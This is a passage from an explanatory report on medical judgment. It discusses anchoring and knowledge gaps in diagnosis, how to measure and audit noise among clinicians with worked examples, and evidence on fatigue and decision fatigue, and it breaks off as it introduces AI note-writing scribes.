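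In the first five experiments, answers ranged from 0 to 100 under every condition. Belle and colleagues treat this spread as noise, but the scenarios did not name the drug or the test, so some doctors may have imagined different patients. The experiments also had no correct answer and did not involve diagnosis. They show that wording can move a doctor's stated intention by about ten points, but they do not show that it leads to a missed disease.

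### Evidence from hospital records

Researchers can use large sets of hospital records to study decisions about real patients. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 emergency visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. All the patients had heart failure and came in short of breath, which can also be a sign of pulmonary embolism. Before the doctor saw them, a nurse recorded the reason for the visit. The nurse's note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits and gave a more general reason, such as "shortness of breath", in the rest.

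If doctors anchor on the note, we would expect them to look for embolism less often when it mentions heart failure. Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same doctor and adjusted for differences between patients, such as previous clots and recent surgery.

- Doctors tested for embolism in 8.8% of visits when the note mentioned heart failure and 13.4% when it did not.
- When they did test, they took 15.5 minutes longer to do so, at about 90 minutes compared with 75.
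- They found an embolism during the emergency visit in 0.08% of patients with the note and 0.23% of those without it.
- Within 30 days, the share of patients with a diagnosed embolism was about the same, at 1.2% and 1.1%.

Ly and colleagues conclude that the note delayed the diagnosis, since the two groups seem to have had embolisms equally often. But nurses do not mention heart failure at random. The patients whose notes mentioned it had more severe heart failure and fewer risk factors for a clot, and the nurse may have noticed swollen legs or other signs that were not in the data. The patients may also have told the doctor that their heart failure was back. JournalFeed, which summarises research for emergency doctors, adds that some of the tests are not specific to embolism. A chest CT scan, for example, can have other purposes.

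These objections weaken the case for anchoring but don't remove it. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the true rate of embolism could have been about a fifth lower in patients with the note, but doctors tested them about a third less often. The practical effect was small. The note appeared in roughly 4,400 visits over eight years, so a gap of 0.15 percentage points means about seven embolisms that doctors did not find in the emergency department. Even in patients without the note, doctors found only about one in five embolisms there. Ly and colleagues accept that anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other factors, and they don't know whether the delays harmed anyone.

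The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer looked for errors of judgment more broadly in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022). They used machine learning to estimate emergency patients' risk of a heart attack from their records, then compared those estimates with doctors' decisions to test. Doctors tested many low-risk patients, who did not benefit. They also left high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died. If doctors had been ordering tests only for money or out of fear of lawsuits, they would have tested too many people but would not have missed so many at high risk.

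A doctor can see things that a record does not contain, so a doctor who disagrees with the model is not necessarily wrong. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked what happened to the patients afterwards. They also compared patients who arrived during shifts when doctors tested more people with those who arrived during shifts when doctors tested fewer, since which shift a patient gets is largely luck. That comparison supported both findings.

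The evidence on why doctors made these errors is more tentative. Doctors seemed to rely on too few signs of risk and to give too much weight to typical ones such as chest pain, which suggests representativeness. This seems to conflict with Gigerenzer's defence of simple rules, though doctors may use a few signs better when they follow a tested rule than when they follow an untested habit. A doctor who relies too much on chest pain may also not know how often heart attacks occur without it.

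### Missing knowledge or biased thinking?

The medical education researcher Geoffrey Norman and his colleagues argue that missing knowledge is a major cause of diagnostic error and that the evidence for blaming biased thinking is much weaker than most people assume. In several experiments, doctors told to be careful and thorough were no more accurate than doctors told to go quickly, although severe time pressure did increase novices' errors. More time should have helped if fast thinking caused the errors and slow thinking corrected them. Staal and colleagues also found that correct diagnoses tend to come faster than wrong ones. This is weaker evidence, because hard cases take longer and are also easier to get wrong.

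The knowledge account predicts that errors fall as doctors learn more. Senior trainees usually make fewer errors than junior ones, but most studies of practising doctors find that accuracy falls slightly with age. This may be because years of work don't add the right kind of knowledge, or because older knowledge goes out of date.

Amoretti and Lalumera take the opposite view, that these errors usually come from doctors misapplying knowledge they already have. Graber and colleagues' finding that faulty knowledge was uncommon supports them, but it depends on the kind of retrospective judgment that Zwaan and colleagues found unreliable. The availability experiments are better evidence because random assignment gives both groups the same knowledge on average. When a recent case misleads one group and not the other, a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Researchers have not reached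 a consensus, according to *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*.

*'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* suggests how the two accounts fit together. In this experiment, 91 junior doctors in Brazil first practised on cases of either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice, comparing the possible diagnoses and getting feedback. A week later, the researchers biased them towards inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. All the doctors then diagnosed six cases that resembled one of these diseases but were something else. Those who had practised on the relevant group of diseases resisted the bias better. The most convincing explanation so far is that a recent case can bring the wrong diagnosis to mind, but a doctor who knows which findings separate it from similar diseases is more likely to reject it. The evidence for this is limited to written cases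 and a gap of only one week between practice and testing.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If biased thinking is the main problem, doctors who learn to recognise biases, or to slow down when one is likely, should make fewer errors across all diseases. If missing knowledge is the main problem, such training should do little. Doctors should instead benefit from learning to tell similar diseases apart or from a list of possible causes of the patient's symptoms, and the benefit should be limited to the diseases they have studied. The researchers in Brazil report that attempts to improve doctors' general reasoning have largely failed, which favours the knowledge account.

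Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis. This should help if the nurse's note causes anchoring, but not if doctors miss an embolism because they don't know how it can present. It could also deprive them of a useful fact, since these patients did have heart failure. JournalFeed suggests keeping the note and training doctors to respond to it better.

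## How much do clinicians disagree, and how is noise measured?

Clinicians mostly agree about clear cases, but on debatable ones they can differ widely, and many change their own answer when they see the same case again. In one British survey, consultants' estimates of the same woman's chance of survival ranged from 0% to 95%. Some of the variation in such studies is reasonable, so a hospital can't judge from the amount of variation alone how much of it to remove.

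### The error equation

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat judgment as a kind of measurement, with the mind as the instrument. The error is the gap between the judgment and the true value. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply the book's error equation to cancer treatment:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

To get the mean squared error, you square each error and take the average. Bias here means statistical bias, the average error. Noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, which measures how far they typically lie from their own average. When a hospital treats its clinicians as interchangeable, the noise among them is system noise, and it can be split up:

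system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Level noise comes from differences between clinicians' average judgments. Wahid and colleagues give the example of a cancer specialist who consistently marks out larger areas for radiotherapy than a colleague. Pattern noise comes from differences in how clinicians respond to particular cases. Part of it is stable and reflects a clinician's lasting habits. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* describes a clinician whose estimates of the risk of death for patients with certain other illnesses are always higher than colleagues' estimates and higher than the clinician's own average. Occasion noise is variation in one clinician's judgments of the same case at different times, for example because of tiredness.

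Suppose three clinicians estimate two patients' risk of death, in per cent.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Clinician B | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Clinician C | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Average of the three | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| True risk | 20 | 50 | 35 |

1. **Bias.** The average answer is 45 and the average true risk is 35, so the bias is 10 and bias² is 100.
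2. **System noise.** For patient 1, the answers lie 10 below, 10 above and exactly on their average of 30. The squares of these gaps average 66.7. For patient 2, the answers lie 20 below, 10 below and 30 above their average of 60, and the squares average 466.7. System noise² is the average of 66.7 and 466.7, which is 266.7.
3. **Level noise.** The clinicians' own averages are 30, 45 and 60, which lie 15 below, exactly on and 15 above the overall average. The squares average 150.
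4. **Pattern noise.** Subtracting 150 from 266.7 leaves 116.7. To see where it comes from, take clinician C, who is 15 points more pessimistic than the group on average. If that were the whole story, C would have answered 45 and 75. C actually answered 30 and 90, which is 15 points lower for one patient and 15 points higher for the other.
5. **Mean squared error.** The six errors are 0, −10, 20, 0, 10 and 40. Their squares average 366.7, which equals 100 + 266.7.

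The equation works in this simple form because the bias is 10 for both patients. If the bias differed between them, we would square each patient's bias and average the squares.

Squaring gives large errors a lot of weight. C's answer of 90 for patient 2 accounts for 1,600 of the 2,200 points of squared error. Squaring also gives overestimates and underestimates of the same size equal weight, which may not suit medicine, because missing a blood clot can kill a patient, while an unnecessary scan rarely does.

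*Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* repeats the book's claim that reducing bias or noise by the same amount reduces total error equally. This is true when the reductions are measured in squared values, but not when they are measured in percentage points, as doctors think of them. In this example, cutting bias by 5 points, from 10 to 5, would lower the mean squared error by 75. Cutting system noise by 5 points, from 16.3 to 11.3, would lower it by about 138, because the noise was larger than the bias.

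Measuring noise does not require knowing the right answer. Without the true risks in the table, we could not calculate the bias or the mean squared error, but system noise² would still be 266.7. This is useful in medicine because we can observe whether a patient dies, but not the patient's true risk of death. To estimate bias, a hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes across many patients.

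### Why only repeated cases reveal occasion noise

Clinician C may always be alarmed by patients like patient 2, or may have been tired that evening. The table would look the same either way because it has only one answer from each clinician for each patient. Researchers can separate occasion noise from stable pattern noise only by having the same clinician judge the same case again without recognising it.

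Suppose a much larger study found the same pattern noise² of 116.7 and showed every case to every clinician twice. If a clinician's two answers to the same case always differed by 10 points, occasion noise² would be half of 10², or 50, because both answers vary. The remaining 66.7 would be stable pattern noise. The study would have to be large because, if each clinician saw only two patients, one bad evening could also raise a clinician's average and look like level noise.

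*Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* reports a pilot study in which twenty intensive care clinicians estimated the risk of death, from 0% to 100%, for the same series of patients. Without telling them, the researchers repeated case 3 as case 51. Clinicians differed from one another in their estimates for the same patient and in their averages across patients, and some gave a different estimate when they saw the repeated case. A single repeated case is enough to show that occasion noise exists but not to measure it well, because clinicians may be more consistent about other patients.

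### How to run a noise audit

In a noise audit, several clinicians judge the same cases independently so that researchers can measure how much their judgements differ. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* gives practical advice for organisations of any kind. A hospital could adapt this advice as follows, adding hidden repeats (cases that clinicians see twice without being told).

1. Choose a judgment for which it should not matter which clinician is on duty, such as who needs intensive care. Write realistic cases and ask for answers on a scale.
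2. Describe the exercise neutrally, as a "decision making study", and promise that nobody will see an individual's answers.
3. Have all the clinicians judge the cases at the same time, without contact with each other.
4. Repeat some cases, far enough apart that people are unlikely to recognise them.
5. Ask the clinicians for their reasons in a questionnaire.
6. Calculate system noise and split it into its parts. Check whether gaps in training, policy or information could explain the differences.
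7. Report the results to the managers who commissioned the audit and recommend changes.

The Uncertainty Project suggests completing the exercise within about half a day. That stops colleagues from comparing answers but probably underestimates occasion noise, because a doctor's mood and tiredness vary less within one morning than over several weeks. A second session a few weeks later would capture more of this noise.

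Wahid and colleagues suggest that radiotherapy departments should regularly measure how much their clinicians' outlines of the same tumour differ. Departments would then know how much variation to expect and could tell whether a new guideline had reduced it.

### One patient, 143 estimates

In *Intensive care admission decisions for a patient with limited survival prospects*, McNarry and Goldhill (2003) described a real patient to doctors in British intensive care units. She was 88, had mild chronic lung disease and had lived independently. Her heart stopped in the emergency department, and two hours after doctors restarted it she was unresponsive and on a ventilator. Of the 146 consultants who replied, 143 estimated her chance of survival.

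The estimates ran from 0% to 95%, but the median was 5% and the middle half of the consultants answered between 2% and 10%. Most of them therefore agreed that she would probably die, though even within that middle half the highest estimate was five times the lowest.

They disagreed much more about what to do. About 60% of the consultants would have admitted her to intensive care and 40% would not. With that split, two consultants picked at random would make the same decision only 52% of the time. Critical Condition, a website run by an intensive care doctor, describes these decisions as "barely better than chance". That fits the level of agreement, but the study could not show how accurate the decisions were, because McNarry and Goldhill did not score them as right or wrong.

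Different forecasts explain part of the disagreement. Among all respondents, including trainees, 32% of those who put the patient's chance of survival below 5% would have admitted her, compared with 79% of those who put it between 5% and 10%. But doctors with similar forecasts made opposite decisions. Five of the doctors who gave her less than a 1% chance would have admitted her, while one who gave her a 20% chance would not.

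Because the survey covered only one patient, we can't tell whether the doctors who refused her are strict with everyone (level noise) or only with very old patients (pattern noise). Doctors also answered without the time pressure of a real emergency, and McNarry and Goldhill could not calculate the response rate.

Studies of real decisions avoid some of these problems. Critical Condition cites one in which decisions to limit life support depended more on which intensive care doctor assessed the patient than on the patient's presenting complaint or other illnesses. However, doctors in ordinary practice see different patients, which could explain some of the variation between doctors.

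### Surgeons and pathologists

The clearest example of level noise comes from cancer surgery. In *Consensus in determining the resectability of locally progressed pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*, five experienced surgeons looked at scans from 200 patients and judged whether they could remove the whole tumour. Three thought it impossible in 72% to 75% of cases, and the other two in 89% and 91%. They all judged the same scans, so differences between patients can't explain the gap.

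How much clinicians disagree also depends on the cases. In *Intersurgeon Variability in Local Treatment Planning*, a Dutch panel assessed patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver and who could not have surgery at first. The surgeons fully agreed in 50% of evaluations, had minor disagreements in 40% and major ones in 10%. Major disagreement rose from 1% at the first assessment to 17% at later ones, when surgeons had to decide whether an operation had become possible.

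To measure how much doctors disagree with themselves, researchers have to ask them to judge the same cases twice. Rutkow did this with surgeons in a 1982 study. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 19 test cases in which surgeons decided whether to operate.

| Share of surgeons who agreed | Number of cases | Share of answers that changed the second time | Number of cases |
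|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 5 | Under 10% | 2 |
| 80–89% | 3 | 10–19% | 5 |
| 70–79% | 3 | 20–29% | 8 |
| 60–69% | 6 | 30–39% | 3 |
| 50–59% | 2 | Over 40% | 1 |

The surgeons were almost evenly divided on the two most disputed cases, where agreement was close to 50%, the lowest possible on a yes-or-no question. More than 95% of them agreed on eight of the nine control cases, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

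Comparing the two halves of the table shows that occasion noise explains only part of the disagreement. If surgeons had no settled opinions and chose at random each time, with a 65% chance of choosing surgery, they would change their answer 46% of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35). By the same calculation, more than 40% of answers should have changed in all eight cases with less than 70% agreement, but this happened in only one. Many surgeons must therefore have had lasting opinions that differed from their colleagues'.

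Pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue, seem to have a bigger problem with occasion noise in borderline cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a large breast biopsy study by Elmore and colleagues, in which agreement was 75.3% overall but only 48% for atypia, where cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. Jackson and colleagues later found that pathologists who were shown the same atypia samples twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, but pathologists seem to agree with themselves hardly more often than with others, so occasion noise probably explains much of the disagreement about atypia.

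The problem also affects judgments that are less difficult or urgent. In *Evaluating Inter- and Intraobserver Agreement on Pectus Carinatum Severity and Treatment Outcomes*, five surgeons twice rated the severity of a condition that makes the breastbone stick out. The average kappa between a surgeon's first and second ratings was 0.54, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and individual surgeons ranged from 0.40 to 0.59.

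These studies show that disagreement is common in many specialties, but their results can't be combined into one noise figure for medicine. Researchers choose cases hard enough to be interesting, and they report percentages, kappas or ranges that can't be converted into each other. A hospital that wants to know its own level of noise has to test its own clinicians on the kinds of patients it treats.

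### What the scoping review can and cannot tell us

Dlugos and colleagues were the first to try to sort medical studies by type of noise. They searched PubMed for "noise" or "random variability" together with "medical decision making", and ended up with 14 studies. None discussed noise as a concept, so two reviewers decided which types each one showed. They found level noise in eight studies and pattern noise in seven.

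We should not use these counts to judge which type is more common, because the review defines pattern noise in two ways. Its text defines it as inconsistency in one professional's decisions, which in Kahneman's scheme is only occasion noise. A table gives the original meaning, an interaction between the judge and the case. This confusion affects the results. For example, some doctors in a study of critical care ordered many treatments and others few, whatever the case, and the reviewers classified this as stable pattern noise when it is level noise.

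The small number of studies is also misleading, because a search for "noise" will miss most research on disagreement. Doctors usually publish that research under names such as "interobserver variability". Dlugos and colleagues acknowledge that noise has other names, but they did not search for them.

Belle and colleagues, who ran experiments on how wording affects prescribing, also use the terms differently. They call different choices about the same case "level noise". In Kahneman's scheme this is system noise, because one can't tell from a single case whether a doctor prescribes more in general.

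### Doctors grading AI answers

The largest recent analysis of disagreement between doctors covers their judgments of AI answers to health questions, not their treatment of patients. Borgohain and Mariathas used HealthBench, a dataset in which doctors decided whether AI answers met written criteria. They analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 doctors across 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of the cases.

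Borgohain and Mariathas then calculated how much of the variation in the judgments came from each source.

- The identity of the doctor explained 2.4%, which they interpret as level noise. Few doctors were much stricter or more lenient than the rest.
- The criterion explained 15.8%, since answers met some criteria more often than others.
- The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. They interpret it as pattern noise and occasion noise combined.

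The 81.8% figure overstates the noise because it includes real differences between the AI answers, some of which meet a criterion while others fail it. Two doctors who correctly pass a good answer and fail a bad one add to the 81.8% even though they don't disagree.

In the earlier example, the three clinicians' six estimates vary partly because patient 2 is sicker than patient 1. This difference contributes 225 to the total variance of 491.7. If we ignored which patient each estimate was for, we would add the 225 to the pattern noise of 116.7 and wrongly attribute 69% of the variance to pattern noise, instead of the correct 24%.

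We can use the disagreement rate to make a rough correction for HealthBench. If we count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, the variance between two doctors judging the same case is half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18. Noise of all kinds therefore still makes up about 60% of the variation. Nearly all of it is pattern or occasion noise, which supports the main conclusion that strict and lenient graders are not the chief problem.

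Nobody can say how much of this noise is occasion noise, because no doctor judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that it might make up 20% to 40% of the case-specific variation, but they base this on the breast biopsy study, which involved a very different task. Level noise was low here but may be higher in ordinary practice, because these doctors were applying written criteria, which leave less room for personal strictness than a decision about whether to operate.

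This noise also makes AI tools harder to test, because doctors' judgments often serve as the answer key. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found that noise in human answers changed the measured performance of both people and ChatGPT, often by a statistically significant margin.

### When is variation justified?

Many doctors would object that variation is not always a fault, because patients want different things, medicine is uncertain and some doctors are better than others. Variation is warranted when it follows from a relevant difference, such as what the patient wants, and unwarranted when it depends only on which clinician was on duty.

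Patients' wishes can justify treating two similar patients differently. They can't directly explain why doctors disagree about one written case, because all the doctors read about the same patient. But if the case leaves out her wishes, doctors may imagine different ones. In the British survey, 59% of respondents wanted more information before deciding on admission, and about half of those who specified what information they wanted mentioned the views of the patient or her family. Some of the disagreement about admission may therefore come from gaps in the questionnaire. Her wishes have no bearing on the survival estimates, because her chance of surviving with full treatment does not depend on what she wants.

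Uncertainty justifies less variation between doctors than it seems to. If the evidence points to a 10% chance of survival, every doctor should say about 10%, however unsure they are whether this patient will live. HealthBench provides some evidence for this. Doctors other than the graders labelled some of its questions as medically ambiguous and others as lacking information. Graders disagreed in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% with only medical ambiguity and 28.0% with missing or unclear information. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding it would leave most of the disagreement in place.

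Uncertainty better justifies disagreement when the decision is yes-or-no. Two doctors who put the chance that an operation will help at 49% and 51% may make opposite recommendations, although their estimates barely differ. If the treatments are about equally good, the patient loses little by getting one rather than the other.

Differences in skill are a more serious objection. If only one doctor in ten recognises a rare disease, she adds to the measured noise by being right. Measuring noise can show that somebody is wrong but not who, and removing it would increase error if everyone copied the wrong colleague. In the worked example, if A and B copied C, system noise would fall to zero but the mean squared error would rise from 366.7 to 850. If B and C copied A instead, the error would fall to 50.

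### How an audit could separate the causes

An audit can account for patients' wishes by stating them in the case description. It could also use two versions of a case, one in which the patient wants every possible treatment and one in which she wants to avoid a ventilator. Variation in doctors' decisions between the versions is warranted, but her wishes can't explain why doctors disagree about the same version.

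The audit should collect forecasts and decisions separately, as McNarry and Goldhill did. For a patient with chest pain, auditors could ask each doctor for the chance of a pulmonary embolism, the lowest chance at which they would order a CT scan, and whether they would order one now. Doctors who give different chances disagree about the facts, and at least some must be wrong. Doctors who agree on the chance but order scans at different thresholds are weighing the risks differently. The hospital could settle that difference with a shared policy or, where the choice is personal, by asking the patient.

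In a 2016 study, more than 750 surgeons read four cases, including appendicitis and a blocked bowel. In three of them, the surgeons were almost evenly split over whether to operate, according to HealthExec's *Surgeons' perceptions of risk of operations vary widely*. The study, *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate*, found that differences in how the surgeons saw the risks and benefits explained 39% of the variation in their decisions. The other 61% could come partly from different values, occasion noise or considerations the researchers did not ask about.

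Giving every doctor the same forecast may not isolate differences in values, because doctors may not accept the forecast. In a survey of neurosurgeons that Dlugos and colleagues describe, some received an evidence-based prognosis for a patient with a severe brain injury and others did not. The middle half of estimates for the chance of a functional recovery ranged from 10% to 40% among those without the prognosis and from 10% to 50% among those with it.

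Giving every doctor the same complete case may understate how much they would disagree at the bedside, because it removes differences in what information they seek. Critical Condition cites a study in which intensive care doctors asked for different information about patients with severe lung disease. An audit could instead let doctors request test results one at a time and record what they ask for.

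To separate skill from noise, the audit has to compare doctors' answers with patients' outcomes. McNarry and Goldhill's second dataset shows that doctors' individual judgment can be valuable. Of 251 past patients in similar or worse condition, 91% died in hospital. On admission, doctors had marked 111 of them as "expected to die", and all but one died. Of the other 140, 85% died. A standard severity score gave the "expected to die" patients almost the same average risk as the whole group, so the doctors seem to have noticed something that the score missed.

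Doctors' predictions may influence patients' outcomes, because doctors who expect a patient to die may stop treatment sooner. An audit should therefore use past cases, whose outcomes the participating clinicians can no longer affect. It should also include enough cases to distinguish skill from luck.

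## What do fatigue and overload do to clinical judgment, and can AI lighten the load?

A noise audit that covertly repeats cases can show that clinicians change their answers, but not why. Tiredness and overload are obvious possible causes, but the evidence is patchier than most people assume. Doctors prescribe and order tests differently late in the day, but the most careful study so far found that working for most of a day had little or no effect on nurses' judgments. AI tools that write clinical notes save some time and seem to reduce exhaustion, but the main trials have not tested whether doctors who use them make better decisions.

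### Five kinds of strain

People use "fatigue" for several different problems, which probably work in different ways.

- Sleep loss makes attention lapse, so a clinician may look at an abnormal result without taking it in. Night work adds to this because the body clock is set for sleep.
- A long run of decisions may make clinicians less willing to think hard about the next one. This is decision fatigue, which Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, describe as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort.
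- Time pressure cuts short the search for information.
- Interruptions push information out of working memory.
- Information overload means that a case contains more facts than a person can hold in mind and compare.

The last two depend on the limits of working memory, which holds only four or five items. Greengrass adds that it keeps them for 10 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them, and that new information easily displaces old. For example, a doctor who has just noticed that a breathless patient stopped taking an anticoagulant may forget this after a nurse interrupts with another patient's ECG.

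Irrelevant material also takes up limited working memory. Psychologists call the effort of ignoring it extraneous load, while intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the case itself. Experience helps, because a familiar pattern takes less effort to process than a set of separate findings. That would fit the earlier finding that severe time pressure increased novices' errors.

Emergency departments combine all five strains. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* (Taylor, Sangal and colleagues, 2024) reports that senior emergency doctors spend only about a minute per patient reading the medical record. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) cites a study in which emergency doctors spent 43% of their time entering data and 28% with patients, and made nearly 4,000 mouse clicks in a busy ten-hour shift.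 A doctor who makes a mistake at four in the morning may be sleepy, rushed and interrupted, so researchers can rarely tell from an ordinary shift which of these caused the mistake.

### When fatigue is noise and when it is bias

Dlugos and colleagues list stress, fatigue, hunger and workload as sources of occasion noise. In their example, a doctor running late at the end of a clinic attributes a patient's chest pain to a muscle strain. Earlier in the day, the same doctor might have ordered more tests.

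Fatigue can also cause bias if it pushes tired doctors' estimates in the same direction. For example, if a patient has a 30% chance of having a bacterial infection, rested doctors might all estimate 30%, while tired doctors all estimate 40%.

If a hospital pooled equal numbers of rested and tired judgments, it would find both bias and noise. The average answer would be 35%, which is 5 points too high, and every answer would be 5 points from that average. Bias² and noise² would each be 25, so the mean squared error would be 50. Because of the noise, patients' treatment would depend on the time of their appointment.

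Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, use an economic theory called rational inattention, which offers one possible explanation of why tired people might all shift their decisions in the same direction. In this theory, a person weighs the benefit of more information against the mental effort of getting it. Fatigue makes that effort greater, so a tired clinician gathers less information and relies more on what they expected before the patient said anything.

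A simple version of the model shows how strong this could be. A nurse has two options, "urgent" and "can wait", and usually rates 20% of patients as urgent. The right answer is worth 1 and the wrong answer 0, and λ (lambda) is the cost of information. For a patient who really is urgent:

chance of choosing "urgent" = 0.2 × e^(1/λ) ÷ (0.2 × e^(1/λ) + 0.8)

With a cost of 0.25, the nurse recognises 93% of urgent patients. If fatigue doubles the cost to 0.5 and the nurse's habits stay the same, the share recognised falls to 65%. As the cost rises further, that share approaches 20%, the rate the nurse would achieve by following habit and ignoring the patient.

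Falling back on habit when tired produces bias if clinicians share the same habit, and noise if their habits differ. Fatigue will push all doctors towards prescribing antibiotics if that is the easy option for every one of them. If one nurse usually sends callers to hospital and another usually tells them to wait, fatigue will make their decisions differ more.

### Different decisions late in the day

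The best-known medical evidence for decision fatigue concerns antibiotics. *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (Linder and colleagues, 2014) examined primary care visits for respiratory infections and found that the odds of a doctor prescribing an antibiotic were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* gives the usual explanation that a prescription satisfies the patient, keeps the visit short and takes less thought. It also cites a study by Philpot and colleagues that found more opioid prescriptions for low-back pain by the end of the day.

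Hsiang and colleagues (2019) found a larger change in orders for cancer screening. Doctors ordered breast cancer screening for about 64% of eligible patients seen at 8 a.m. and 48% of those seen at 5 p.m. For bowel cancer, the figures were 37% and 23%. Time pressure may explain some of this drop, since a doctor running late can put off discussing screening until the next visit.

Surgeons' decisions may also change during a session. Andersson and colleagues describe an earlier study, led by one of their team, in which an orthopaedic clinic scheduled operations for about 40% of the patients seen first in a half-day session and about 20% of those seen last.

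These studies found more antibiotic and opioid prescriptions but fewer screening orders and operations. Researchers have explained all of these results as tired doctors choosing the easy option. That may be true, but it is simple to decide which option was easy after seeing the results. If surgeons had operated more often late in the day, someone could have argued that agreeing to surgery is easier than explaining to a patient why it won't help. Few researchers in this field had committed to a prediction before seeing their data.

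### How patient mix can look like fatigue

Andersson and colleagues studied the records of nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person. The nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight, a pattern that looks very much like fatigue.

But the callers probably differ too. When primary care clinics close, people who would have gone there may phone instead, and someone who calls at midnight is less likely to have a problem that could wait. If nurses gave the top rating to every seriously ill caller and to 5% of the rest, a rise in the share of seriously ill callers from 10% in the morning to 15% in the evening would raise the share of top ratings from 14.5% to 19.3%. That is almost exactly the observed increase, and it could occur even if fatigue had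 no effect on the nurses' ratings.

Scheduling can produce the same pattern as fatigue. If a clinic books its most likely candidates for surgery first, its surgeons will recommend fewer operations as the session goes on. The antibiotic and screening studies adjusted for differences between patients, but could do so only for differences that were in the records.

The Swedish advice line offers a way around this problem because its morning and afternoon shifts overlap. In the early afternoon, nurses who had worked for an average of 6.5 hours took calls alongside colleagues who had started about 36 minutes earlier. The tired group had handled about 26 calls and the fresh group about four. Callers reached whichever nurse was free, so both groups should have had similar patients.

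The team first explored older records, then published their predictions and methods before they got the new data. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and would more often choose their own most common rating for that kind of problem. They tested both predictions during the overlap between shifts and by comparing calls just before and just after a break.

| Comparison | Urgency rating (scale of 0 to 4) | Odds of choosing the nurse's usual rating |
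|---|---|---|
| End of shift, compared with start of shift | 0.07 points higher | 7% higher |
| Before a break, compared with after it | 0.06 points lower | 9% lower |

None of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero, and the results for breaks were in the opposite direction to the prediction. Andersson and colleagues calculated that each result was at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

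That ratio, called a Bayes factor, overstates the evidence because it depends on how large an effect the researchers allow for in advance. Their model allowed for changes far bigger than the rating scale itself, which makes a small real effect look like no effect. If they had assumed an effect about as large as the one they planned to detect, a fifth of a standard deviation, the end-of-shift result for urgency would be roughly neutral between an effect and no effect.

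The end-of-shift effect on urgency is plausibly between zero and about 0.15 points, and even 0.15 points is too small to matter much for most callers. An effect even half as large as the one at the orthopaedic clinic would almost certainly have shown up.

The finding is strong evidence against the idea that a few hours of decisions reliably wear down clinical judgment. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of fatigue, such as that of a doctor who has been awake all night, because the main comparison covered daytime work. Nobody measured how tired the nurses felt or whether their ratings were right. The nurses also used software that guided them through each caller's symptoms, which may have kept their judgments steady. If so, the study would support the case for decision hygiene.

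### Shorter shifts and fewer distractions

Intensive care is a good place to study the effects of sleep loss, because junior doctors there have often worked for 24 hours or more at a stretch. In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*, Landrigan and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned first-year doctors at a Boston hospital to work either these long shifts or a schedule that limited shifts to about 16 hours. Doctors on the long shifts made serious errors 36% more often.

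A larger trial had the opposite result. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan et al., 2020) compared similar schedules in six children's intensive care units. Junior doctors made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the shorter shifts and 79 on the longer ones. But doctors on the shorter shifts also looked after more patients (8.8 each, compared with 6.7), and the difference in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this.

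The two trials probably mean that sleep helps, but that a hospital can cancel out the benefit by giving rested doctors too many patients. A hospital that shortens shifts without hiring more staff may therefore leave its doctors less tired but overloaded. Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, and the woman with tuberculosis acquired her false history of heart failure during a handover.

The evidence on distraction is also mixed. Dlugos and colleagues cite a study of trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology in which 63% made at least one unsafe clinical decision when researchers distracted them as they operated. That figure alone doesn't show how much harm the distractions did, since some trainees would have made an unsafe decision anyway. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* found no evidence that interruptions harmed diagnosis.

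These results may be compatible. A doctor interrupted while reading can reread the page, but a surgeon with both hands occupied has to keep the operation in mind while answering a question about another patient, and working memory has little room for both.

### What AI note-writers save

Writing notes takes up much of a doctor's day, so the most direct attempt to lighten the load with AI is the ambient scribe, which drafts notes automatically. The clinician still has to check and sign each draft. In principle, scribes could improve decisions by letting doctors focus on the patient, giving them more time or leaving them less exhausted.

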